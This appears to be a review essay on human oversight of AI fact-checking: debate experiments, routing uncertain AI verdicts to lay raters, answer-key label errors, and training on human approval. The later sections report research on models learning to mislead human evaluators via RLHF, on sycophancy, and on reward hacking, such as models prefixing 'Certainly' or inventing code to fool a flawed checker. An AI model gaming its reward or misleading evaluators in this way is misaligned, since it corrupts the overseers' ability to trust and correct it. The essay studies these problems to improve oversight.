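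In the most recent debate experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, argued both sides of questions about little-known science and technology. One question was whether the United States had a market for supersonic flight to restrict in the 1970s. The debaters' only advantage was knowing more than the judges, since they had no hidden document. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and did not improve with a single adviser.

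That is a statistically significant gain, but the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply that there were 92 judges, too few to be sure that even their final score was better than guessing. Another group read the debates before discussing them and improved from 52% to 63%, so the benefit is probably real. Even so, people who had read a debate chose the wrong answer about four times in ten. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model than the debaters, was right 85% of the time before reading any debate, probably because it already knew many of the facts.

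### What professionals ask for

Nearly all these participants were lay people, and professionals may use AI advice differently. The interview study by Warren and colleagues cites an experiment in which written explanations helped lay people spot disinformation but did not help journalists. The journalists may have needed less help, or something other than an explanation of the verdict.

Warren and colleagues interviewed ten professionals, who wanted to be able to repeat a tool's work. They asked for the searches it had run, the sources it had checked, why those sources were chosen, and the exact passage or video frame that supported its verdict. Their own articles have to meet the same standard so that readers can follow every step. One interviewee had received a 20-page academic paper about how a tool worked and said no journalist would understand it.

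They also wanted a tool to explain its doubts. Several did not know how to interpret a confidence score, and one asked how 65 differed from 74. Another said a "70%" with no explanation would make him more sceptical, but he would welcome a warning that a key report came from a scientist with several retracted papers. If the evidence is incomplete, a fact-checker needs to know what is missing in order to look for it.

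Interviews show what people want, which may not be what makes them more accurate. Si and colleagues gave one group explanations that cited passages shown beside them, and people still accepted most of the wrong explanations. But those were lay workers, and a professional who opens every source might have caught more. A specific statement of what is missing might work better than a citation or a plain "unsure", because it gives the reviewer something to look for.

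### Judging before or after the advice

In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges reached their own verdict before they saw the AI's, as is commonly suggested, but this gave them only limited protection. About half of those who were right at first changed their minds after an adviser argued for the wrong answer. Nobody in the study saw the advice first, so the study can't show whether judges would have done even worse that way.

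A stronger reason to record the first verdict is that it preserves an independent human judgement, which matters when developers use the verdicts as reference labels. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims in Si and colleagues' experiment. It would score about 82% against the verdicts of people who had read its explanations, because they copied many of its mistakes, and about 72% against the verdicts of people who had seen only the passages. The 82% figure overstates ChatGPT's accuracy, and the error would be hard to notice because the labels would still have come from people.

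The best way to use a person to supervise an AI depends on which of them is better at the task. A professional who knows a subject better than the AI can reasonably see its verdict and have the final say. A lay checker who is weaker than the AI will probably help more by searching for evidence without seeing its verdict, or by checking only the claims the AI handles badly. Jain and colleagues tested several such arrangements in a ten-condition experiment at Google DeepMind.

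This is a problem for the AI-first view, which relies on people to review the AI's work. In both experiments that reported the figures, lay people caught little more than a third of the wrong verdicts or arguments they saw. A developer who depends on human review should measure that share by planting wrong verdicts among the real ones. The developer should also count how many right verdicts the reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every mistake.

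## Dividing claims between AI and human checkers

A lay checker who is less accurate than an AI overall may still do better on the claims that are hardest for the AI. Jain and colleagues tested this idea on real AI answers in a Google DeepMind study, which is the main evidence for combining AI and human checkers. Sending the AI's least certain verdicts to people raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. In two follow-ups in 2026, the gain was hard to reproduce with newer models.

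### The sentences, the raters and the AI checker

The test set contained 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters saw the user's prompt and the whole answer but judged only one sentence. In the researchers' example, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the sentence to check says that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae.

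The raters were lay people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. They read a short tutorial and had to pass a quiz on it. In the first wave, 475 of them judged the sentences without AI help, and each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average.

The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted the most relevant passages, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict. A sentence counted as accurate only if all its claims were accurate.

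The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence. A program discarded the runs with formatting errors, which left about 33. The most common verdict among these became the AI's verdict. The share of runs that agreed with it became its confidence, so the checker never had to estimate its own confidence. If 20 of 33 runs produced the verdict "accurate", that became the AI's verdict, with a confidence of 0.61.

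### Routing by confidence

Jain and colleagues set the threshold at 0.62 and replaced the AI's verdict with the raters' majority verdict when agreement among the AI's runs was at or below it. A split of 20 runs to 13 (0.61) therefore went to people, but a split of 21 to 12 (0.64) did not. The rule sent people 280 sentences, or 15% of the total. The counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages.

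| AI confidence | Sentences | AI right | Human majority right | Right after routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 1,513 (92%) | 1,346 (82%) | 1,513 |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 169 (61%) | 200 (71%) | 200 |
| All | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,546 (80.6%) | 1,713 (89.3%) |

(An appendix to the study gives 84.7% instead of 80.6% for the human majority. The routed total is the same either way, because it uses people's verdicts only on the 280 sentences.)

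The net gain was about 30 sentences, but people also introduced mistakes, so they must have corrected more than 30. If people's errors on these sentences were independent of the AI's, they corrected about 79 of its 111 mistakes and overturned about 49 of its 169 correct verdicts.

Routing worked because people and the AI failed on different sentences. The AI's accuracy was 32 percentage points lower on sentences it was uncertain about than on those it was confident about. People's accuracy fell by only 11 points, so they were more accurate than the AI on the uncertain sentences.

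Jain and colleagues say that routing also requires a well-calibrated AI checker, meaning that, for example, verdicts given a confidence of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time. But calibration is not enough, because the checker's confidence must also separate right verdicts from wrong ones. A checker that gave every verdict a confidence of 0.88 and was right 88% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not show which verdicts to send to people.

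### Which help improved the raters' verdicts

The researchers then asked whether the AI could help people check the 280 sentences, even though it checked them less well than people did. In the second wave, they divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without the AI, and each of the others saw a different part of its output. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters in five of the groups.

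| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two such outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

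(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.)

Search results with quotations were the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. One possible reason is that the AI sometimes found the right web page but drew the wrong conclusion from it, and a rater who saw only the quotation could still draw the right one.

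The reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right but caused heavy over-reliance when it was wrong, so the overall gain was small and not significant. A verdict with a confidence score and no reasoning also misled people. Neither an on-screen warning that the AI's output could be misleading nor a bonus for accurate ratings prevented this. The two opposed outputs avoided over-reliance but did not help raters. They contained twice as much text as any other version, and the researchers suspect that some raters ignored it.

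The best kind of help depends on which claims raters receive. If the rates in the table held for other sentences, seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict would help a rater more than seeing quotations alone once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. But above about 76%, the AI's verdict would be more accurate than the rater's, and a developer should accept it. Showing raters the full output would therefore be the best choice for almost no claims.

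These figures describe individual raters, and routing works better with a majority verdict. The researchers therefore repeated the version with quotations and collected more ratings for each sentence. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, compared with 71.3% for the unassisted majority in the first wave. Overall accuracy after routing was 91.3%.

That is the study's best result, but the quotations may not fully explain it. Raters from the earlier waves could take part again, and the comparison group was the first wave's unassisted raters, who had less practice. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed.

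### What changed as raters improved

Practice seems to have mattered a great deal. In the third wave, unassisted raters were more accurate on the 280 sentences, and routing those sentences to them raised overall accuracy to 90.3%. Their majority verdict must have been right on about 78% of the sentences, up from 71%.

Help from the AI no longer improved accuracy noticeably. Routing to raters who saw quotations reached 90.5%, 0.2 points more than routing to raters without help. Accuracy was 89.3% when raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, and 88.9% when a confidence score was added to those. On the 280 sentences, the version with the confidence score reduced the accuracy of individual raters from 74.1% to 70.0%. Since these groups all worked in the same period, the 0.2 points is a fairer estimate of what quotations add for practised raters than the two-point difference between 89.3%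 and 91.3%.

The harm from confidence scores is surprising, because every score shown with these sentences was 62% or lower, which should have made raters cautious. In a separate online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people make less effort when the AI is confident. That cannot easily explain the harm here, because the AI's stated confidence was low, but it is a reason not to routinely ask people to review confident verdicts.

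Jain and colleagues conclude that assistance has to change as raters become more skilled, but the quotations may never have helped as much as the second wave suggested. The study compared nine kinds of help with no assistance, and the *p*-value for quotations was 0.023. If none of the nine had any effect, the chance of at least one difference this large would still be about one in five. The evidence that raters over-relied on reasoning and verdicts is much stronger, with *p*-values below 0.001.

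The researchers also tried giving people different kinds of help depending on how confident the AI was, but this did not improve accuracy. The best threshold hardly varied with the kind of help and was never above 0.75.

### Whether the labels and the threshold favoured routing

The whole result depends on reference labels from other people. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and the majority verdict became its label. The researchers dropped any sentence that at least one rater thought did not need checking. They reviewed some of the labels and found them very accurate, but they don't report an error rate or how often the three raters agreed.

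The three raters could label a sentence only as accurate or inaccurate, so they could not record that the evidence was insufficient. The evidence probably did not settle some of the Gemini sentences, and their labels would then depend on how strict the raters were. Such sentences are likely to be common among the 280, because the AI's runs would probably split on borderline cases.

Fifteen wrong labels, only 5% of the 280, would therefore erase the gain from routing if they all favoured people. The gain was about 30 sentences, and correcting a label on which people and the AI disagreed would take one sentence from the people's score and add one to the AI's, changing the difference between them by two. There is no evidence that the errors were this one-sided, although lay and trained raters could share habits such as approving a sentence that is mostly right.

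Other choices favoured the AI. It had learned from the work of trained fact-checkers, who may have applied much the same standards as the people who wrote the labels, while the lay raters had only a short tutorial. Raters' answers also counted as mistakes when they said they could not judge a sentence, a penalty the AI avoided because it always gave a verdict.

The choice of threshold is a smaller problem. Jain and colleagues picked 0.62 because it gave one of the best results on the same 1,918 sentences, which, as they acknowledge, makes the gain look somewhat larger than it would be on new ones. Many other thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the result does not depend on choosing exactly 0.62. The third wave supplied new human ratings but used the same sentences and AI verdicts, so it could not test whether the threshold would work on others.

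### Follow-ups with newer models

Jain also led two studies in 2026 that covered a wider range of tasks and tested the routing rules on different items from those used to fit them. The results of both were less favourable to routing, although Jain is a leading supporter of the combination view.

In the first study, *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, routing items between lay people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, raised accuracy on 952 test items from 68.9% to 69.3%. The items ranged from science questions to detecting deception, and there were far too few to distinguish a 0.4-point gain from chance. The part closest to fact-checking was FACTS Search, a set of questions that usually require a web search. Accuracy on its 180 test questions rose from 86.7% to 88.3%, or three more right answers. On the 20 questions where the AI was least confident, people got nine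 right and the AI six, which fits that gain.

The researchers left another set of factual questions out of the routing test because the AI answered 98.3% of them correctly. People answered 81.7% correctly and could have added very little. This was reasonable in a study of how to combine people and AI, but a developer's own workload will include many such easy questions, so the average gain would be even smaller.

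The second study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), tested routing on eight sets of tasks with two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Three lay people judged each item. For each of 260 combinations of task, model and confidence measure, the researchers counted only the routing rule that did best on the test items. Even so, routing was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the AI or the people alone, whichever was better.

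The average conceals an informative contrast on 240 questions from FACTS Search.

| Who answered | With Sonnet | With Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 81.2% | 89.2% |
| People alone | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Best routing rule | 86.2% | 89.6% |
| Always choosing whichever was right | 91.2% | 93.3% |

Routing raised accuracy by five points with Sonnet, more than in the DeepMind study, but produced just one more correct answer with Gemini. Gemini alone was also more accurate than Sonnet and people together, so a developer using Sonnet would have gained more accuracy by switching to Gemini than by hiring three people per question.

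The last row shows why routing is difficult with a strong AI. People knew the answer to about 10 of the 26 questions that Gemini got wrong, but they were wrong on about 31 that it got right. A routing rule has to send people the 10 without also sending them too many of the 31. If it sends them both groups, accuracy falls by nearly nine points.

It is also unclear how independent the human answers were, because some raters may have asked a chatbot. The instructions for these questions did not say whether raters could search the web, and the researchers do not know what tools the raters used.

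Shi and colleagues argue that people could still add a lot, because people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all 3,957 items. People's errors also overlapped less with either model's errors than the two models' errors did with each other. Both findings support the combination view's premise that people make different mistakes from AI. But some items were yes/no questions, and a person answering those by coin toss would also be right on half of the AI's errors and would share its mistakes only by chance. The FACTS Search result is more convincing because raters had to write the answers themselves.

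The study also confirmed that showing people the AI's conclusions can mislead them. Some raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. On FACTS Search, this cut their accuracy by 26 points. Sonnet had written these answers without searching the web, so they were guesses. Across all the tasks, unassisted people were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 20.6% for people who saw its candidates.

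### Mistakes the AI is confident about

Confidence-based routing cannot correct mistakes the AI is confident in. In the DeepMind study, about 125 of the AI's 236 mistakes, more than half, never reached a person because the AI's confidence was above 0.62. Even if people had judged all 280 sentences sent to them correctly, overall accuracy would have been 93.5%.

Raising the threshold would send human checkers more of the AI's mistakes, but also many more verdicts that the AI got right. On sentences above the threshold, the AI was right 92% of the time and the majority of lay raters 82%. Sending 100 of these sentences to lay raters would produce about ten more wrong verdicts than leaving them to the AI.

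Repeated runs are a weak safeguard against this kind of mistake. If an outdated page comes first in the search results, the AI may rely on it in all 50 runs and reach a confidence of 1.

The problem was severe in some newer tests. With Gemini 3 Flash, one rule used by Shi and colleagues sent only 54 of 3,163 items to people and obtained 15 of the 418 corrections they could have supplied. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), a model that labelled text for empathy reported confidence of at least 0.9 on 78% of the items, but only 38% of those labels were right. Confidence was more informative on most of the other tasks in that study, so a developer has to test how informative it is for the kind of claim being checked.

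*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) measures a model's certainty and the consistency of its reasoning, and uses both to decide how to check each claim. This could expose some mistakes that a single score misses, but not those where the model is both certain and consistent. Letting the AI decline to answer, as in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026), has the same limit, because an AI can withhold only the verdicts it is unsure of.

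Another option is to route claims by subject instead of confidence. Shi and colleagues had a language model read each question and decide who should answer it, using patterns from the earlier follow-up. One pattern was that people do well on facts they can look up, so the model sent them 98% of the FACTS Search questions. The result was about four points less accurate than the AI alone, though a difference that size could be chance. Routing rules based on one AI's weaknesses may also not suit a newer AI.

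A developer can look for confident mistakes by having experts check a random sample of the AI's confident verdicts. If the error rate were the same as in the DeepMind study, a sample of 460 would include about 35 mistakes. Checking the sample would correct few mistakes directly, but it could show that they cluster in, say, claims about recently changed regulations, and the developer could then send all such claims to people. The experts would have to be more accurate than the AI on these claims, which the lay raters were not.

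The DeepMind result supports the combination view when the AI checker is less confident about the claims it is more likely to get wrong, and people judge those claims better than it does. The results for Gemini 3 Flash favour the AI-first view when the checker is stronger and only lay raters are available. These studies did not test sending claims to professional fact-checkers, who might correct more of the AI's uncertain verdicts and could also audit its confident ones.

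## What human error does to a model's measured and trained truthfulness

In the study by Jain and colleagues, fifteen wrong reference labels could have cancelled the whole gain from routing. The harm from wrong labels depends on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern, and on whether a developer uses the labels to score a model or to train it.

### Random errors in an answer key

Suppose an AI checker gives yes/no verdicts with a true accuracy of *A*, and a share *e* of the reference labels is wrong at random. The key marks a verdict correct if the verdict and the label are both right. It also does so if both are wrong, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. The checker's score is therefore:

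measured accuracy = *A*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *A*)*e* = *e* + *A*(1 − 2*e*)

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect checker scores 90%. Checkers with true accuracies of 95% and 90% score 86% and 82%. Their order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from five points to four, because every difference in accuracy is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the share of wrong labels.

Smaller gaps between scores are harder to detect. If the answer key is perfect and each checker gets a separate random set of claims, researchers need about 430 claims per checker to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 95% accuracy from 90%. If 10% of the labels are wrong, they need about 1,300. A larger test can therefore recover the correct ranking, but the measured scores will still be too low.

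*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a real test with almost this error rate. RVL-CDIP is a collection of documents that models sort into categories, and about 10.5% of its labels are wrong. Successive generations of one leading model differ by only 0.19 to 0.82 points on it, so the audit concludes that the test cannot show which of the top models is more accurate.

### Errors the model shares with the labellers

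Model rankings become unreliable when a model makes the same mistakes as the people who labeled the test. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model that reproduces every mistake scores 100% despite being right only 90% of the time, while a model that is always right scores 90%. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) warned that where label errors are common, the model with the best score may not be the best model.

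A model trained on labels from the same source as the test labels can pick up the labellers' mistakes. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* re-scored nine models on 640 items from four datasets that test whether one text supports another. Two experts, who saw neither the original labels nor the AI's, had corrected between 6% and 21% of the labels in each dataset. GPT-4 rose from third place to first. DeBERTa-v3, which the researchers had trained on other items from the same datasets, fell from second to eighth.

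The formula for random errors helps to show what happened. On average, 13% of the labels were wrong.

| Model | Accuracy on corrected labels | Score expected if label errors were random | Actual score on original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83% | 74% | 73% |
| DeBERTa-v3, trained on the datasets' labels | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| A similar model with extra training, also trained on them | 87% | 77% | 87% |

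GPT-4's score was about what random errors would produce. The two models trained on the datasets' own labels scored nine or ten points higher, which suggests that they had learned the labellers' habits along with the task.

The method caused part of GPT-4's rise, though, because the experts reviewed a label only if a group of AI models that included GPT-4 had contradicted it. Every correction therefore moved a label towards the group's answer.

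### When most marked errors are label errors

As models improve, wrong labels account for more of their apparent errors. The table applies the formula to 1,000 claims, of which 100 have wrong labels.

| Checker's true accuracy | Measured accuracy | Verdicts marked wrong | Of these, verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 260 | 80 (31%) |
| 90% | 82% | 180 | 90 (50%) |
| 95% | 86% | 140 | 95 (68%) |
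| 99% | 89% | 108 | 99 (92%) |

Half of the checker's marked errors are actually mistakes in the key when the checker is wrong as often as the key. Once the checker is more accurate than the key, a developer who studies those marked errors to improve it is mostly studying the key's mistakes. No checker can be expected to score above 90% here unless it shares some of those mistakes, so a score well above 90% is a warning sign that it does.

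In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) ran four large models on 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. At least one model contradicted the human label on about 40% of the items. AI judges then discarded the cases in which the model's reasoning looked faulty, which left 344 for the researchers to read. The label was wrong in 117 of these, the item was ambiguous in 159, and the model was clearly wrong in 68.

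These figures overstate how often the models were right, because the AI judges had already removed the weakest arguments. Across all of the roughly 700 disputed items, the researchers found wrong labels in about 17%. They read the model's reasoning before deciding, which may have persuaded them in some doubtful cases. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items moved MiniCheck, a small specialised checker, from second to fifth place among nine. But the review started from items on which large models disagreed with the label, so the changes were likely to benefit other large models.

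In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), 51% of the errors made by the best of 103 image-recognition models were on images for which the answer key accepted no correct answer. Also accepting the correct answers raised the model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%. The benchmark consisted of images that earlier models had failed on, which concentrates label errors, so the share is probably lower on ordinary tests. The corrections changed the models' scores more than their rankings, as one would expect if most of the label errors were random.

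### When people miss false claims

Human verdicts also measure a model's truthfulness more directly, when people read its claims and count how many are true. Here the two kinds of mistake are seldom equally common. Let *s* be the share of true claims that people accept, *α* the share of false claims that they accept, and *θ* the share of the model's claims that are really true. People then accept this share of its claims:

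accepted share = *sθ* + *α*(1 − *θ*)

Suppose people accept 95% of true claims and 40% of false ones. They will accept 84% of the claims of a model that is right 80% of the time, and 92% of the claims of a model that is right 95% of the time. These rates overstate the weaker model's accuracy and understate the stronger one's, so an improvement of 15 points is measured as about eight. The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by *s* − *α*, the acceptance rate for true claims minus the rate for false ones, which is 0.55 here. *s* − *α* also determines whether people's verdicts are good enough for training.

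### Training on human approval

A model rewarded for claims that people accept is also rewarded for false claims they miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that such training can raise evaluators' error rates, though in part of their experiment the reward model could not see the text the answers were about. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a related problem, in which people's preferences bias the reward towards answers that agree with the user.

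Most of the newer experiments use an automatic checker instead of people, so researchers can control its mistakes. The model writes several answers to each question, the checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the answers marked right more likely.

A checker may not have to be very good for a model to learn from it. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) showed mathematically that if the checker's errors are random, whether the model improves depends only on whether *s* is larger than *α*. If it is, right answers earn more reward on average and gradually displace wrong ones, however noisy the individual verdicts are. If the two rates are equal, the model learns nothing, and if *α* is larger, it gets worse. In the paper's experiments on programming tasks, training switched between improving the model and making it worse at the predicted point. By this standard,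 the careless readers in the example, with a gap of 0.55 between the two rates, would be good enough.

Even random checker errors slow learning, so a model trained on a fixed budget ends up performing worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, lists one result from Rad and colleagues in which a model trained with a checker with a gap of 0.3 scored 14.6 to 16.0, compared with 20.8 with a perfect checker.

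The argument fails when the model can learn which wrong answers the checker will accept. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker that was perfect except for one deliberate flaw. In one version, it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin its answers with that word, and its accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker, according to figures in Gupta and Joshi. When the word was "python" instead, the model began writing what looked like computer code with an invented result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

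A checker that accepts any answer containing a certain word can look almost perfect at the start, because few answers contain that word. Once the model uses the word in every answer, the checker accepts everything and the gap between *s* and *α* disappears. Measuring the checker before training would not have revealed this danger. Egashira and colleagues also found that a checker that accepted answers slightly off in only one direction did more harm than one that accepted them in both directions, although it made fewer mistakes at first.

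Some human errors follow patterns that a model could exploit in this way. If people pass an answer because most of it is right, the model can get a false statement approved by surrounding it with true ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models trained on such labels may inherit this averaging bias. Overlooking a wrong digit is less dangerous if people do it at random, since the model cannot learn when such an error will go unnoticed.

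Systematically rejecting certain true answers did much less damage. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and kept improving. Similarly, a model whose raters reject true claims they cannot verify might learn to leave those claims out, which would make its answers less informative but no less accurate.

### Why errors do not always cancel out

A wrong label that stays attached to the same question is another exception. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined a claim that models learn mathematics almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from right ones. At least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. With these removed, a model trained on wrong answers was nine points less accurate on a standard test than one trained on right answers.

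Another experiment used real human mistakes. People had translated 600 questions into database queries, and 372 of the translations (62%) were wrong. Models trained on the original queries were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on corrected ones. The 62% error rate is far higher than in most fact-checking data, but in the mathematics experiment, making only 10% of the answers wrong still lowered accuracy by 1.5%. Methods designed to compensate for wrong labels did not help noticeably, and some of them assume that errors are independent of the question.

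If the answer key wrongly lists a charge for calling an ambulance in Japan, the reward pushes the model towards that answer every time the question comes up. Correct labels on other claims cannot cancel the error, because they contain no information about Japanese ambulances. They can still teach the model a general habit, such as looking for a source before answering. Mistakes scattered over thousands of claims are therefore more likely to average out for habits than for individual facts.

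Developers can reduce the damage by mixing in better verdicts. In the arithmetic experiments, using a perfect checker on one training step in ten largely restored learning where it had stalled, but where accuracy had collapsed, the researchers had to use it on every second step. For factual claims, this would mean paying for careful expert verdicts throughout training.

A cheaper method is to use other AI models to find suspect labels. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, reversing the training labels that a group of models contradicted with high confidence improved the trained model by up to 4%, while reversing random labels did not help. This works only if the group does not make the same mistakes as the labellers.

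### Correcting scores from a careful sample

If experts carefully adjudicate a random sample of claims, a developer can estimate *s* and *α* and then work backwards from the share that ordinary checkers accepted:

*θ* = (accepted share − *α*) / (*s* − *α*)

In the example, people accepted 92.25% of the better model's claims, so its true rate is (0.9225 − 0.40) / 0.55, or 95%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to correct scores from AI judges and extends it to imperfect human verdicts.

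The correction can give a less precise estimate than the expert verdicts alone. If lay checkers judge 5,000 of this model's claims and experts adjudicate another 200, Choi and colleagues' uncertainty formula gives a margin of about six points either way. If the developer ignored the lay verdicts and counted the true claims among the 200, the margin would be about three points. The correction does worse mainly because any error in *s* affects the 95% of claims that are true, and dividing by 0.55 nearly doubles that error. The estimate of *α* adds a smaller amount of uncertainty because it is based on only about ten false claims.

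Choi and colleagues found the same problem in practice when they had eight models judge one another's answers to a set of multiple-choice questions. For only six of the 56 pairs of judge and judged model, correcting the AI judge's score would have needed fewer human labels than checking the answers directly. The problem is worse with very small samples. In simulations reported in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), a sample of 20 contained about three items of the rarer kind, and the acceptance rate estimated from them had a typical error of 0.3.

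*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares this correction with another that starts from the experts' result and adjusts it according to whether the ordinary checkers accepted a larger share of the claims in the large set than in the experts' sample. With the same 200 and 5,000 claims, the margin would be about 2.7 points, so adding the 5,000 lay verdicts would make the estimate slightly more precise than the experts' 200 alone.

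The first method has the advantage that a developer can reuse *s* and *α* for other models, as long as checkers are equally good at judging them all. That assumption is risky. Gupta and Joshi cite an AI checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one, and people may also find a better model's mistakes harder to spot. Both methods also assume that the experts are right, so neither can remove a mistake that experts and ordinary checkers share.

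A developer can plant known errors among the claims to get enough false ones to measure *α*. But the planted errors have to be as hard to notice as the model's own. If people accept 20% of the planted errors but 40% of the model's own, a model that is right 80% of the time gets a corrected score of 85%. Developers who train on human approval also have to repeat the test as the model changes, since it may learn to make different mistakes.

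### Disagreement and human scores

Some claims have no single true label, so correcting for annotator error cannot recover one. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats human labels as imperfect measurements and allows the true label to differ between annotators on subjective tasks. If six out of ten professionals call a borderline claim true, a benchmark could give 0.6 of a point for a verdict of "true" and 0.4 for "false". This assumes that the professionals disagree because they apply different standards. If four of them missed a document, the benchmark would reward their mistake, so its builders need to know the professionals' reasons as well as their verdicts.

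Averaging ratings can hide disagreement between experts. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports expert ratings of AI answers about mental health. When the experts rated how well each answer kept to proper boundaries, the intraclass correlation was 0.087, so only about 9% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the answers. An average of such ratings may match no expert's opinion, and a model trained on it would learn the raters' quirks.

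A model's score is easier to interpret when the benchmark also reports how well people do on the same test. If another professional scores 85% against the answer key, readers can learn little about a model's weaknesses from its score of 86%. But *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that only 146 papers included a human baseline, while 305 did not.

Readers can interpret a human score only if they know how the researchers obtained it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, calls for details on how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds a requirement to define what counts as correct and explain why the answer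 key is valid. For fact-checking, that explanation should include an estimate of the key's error rate, since a checker that scores 86% could be right 95% of the time if the key contains errors.

Human fact-checkers' verdicts work best as an answer key when the models being compared are clearly less accurate than the key and were not trained on labels from the same source. When a model is about as accurate as the key, a disagreement between them is weak evidence that the model is wrong, and a few hundred carefully adjudicated claims are more useful than thousands of quick verdicts. Using human verdicts for training requires more caution than using them for scoring, because a model can learn to exploit a weakness in human judgment that would barely affect its test score.
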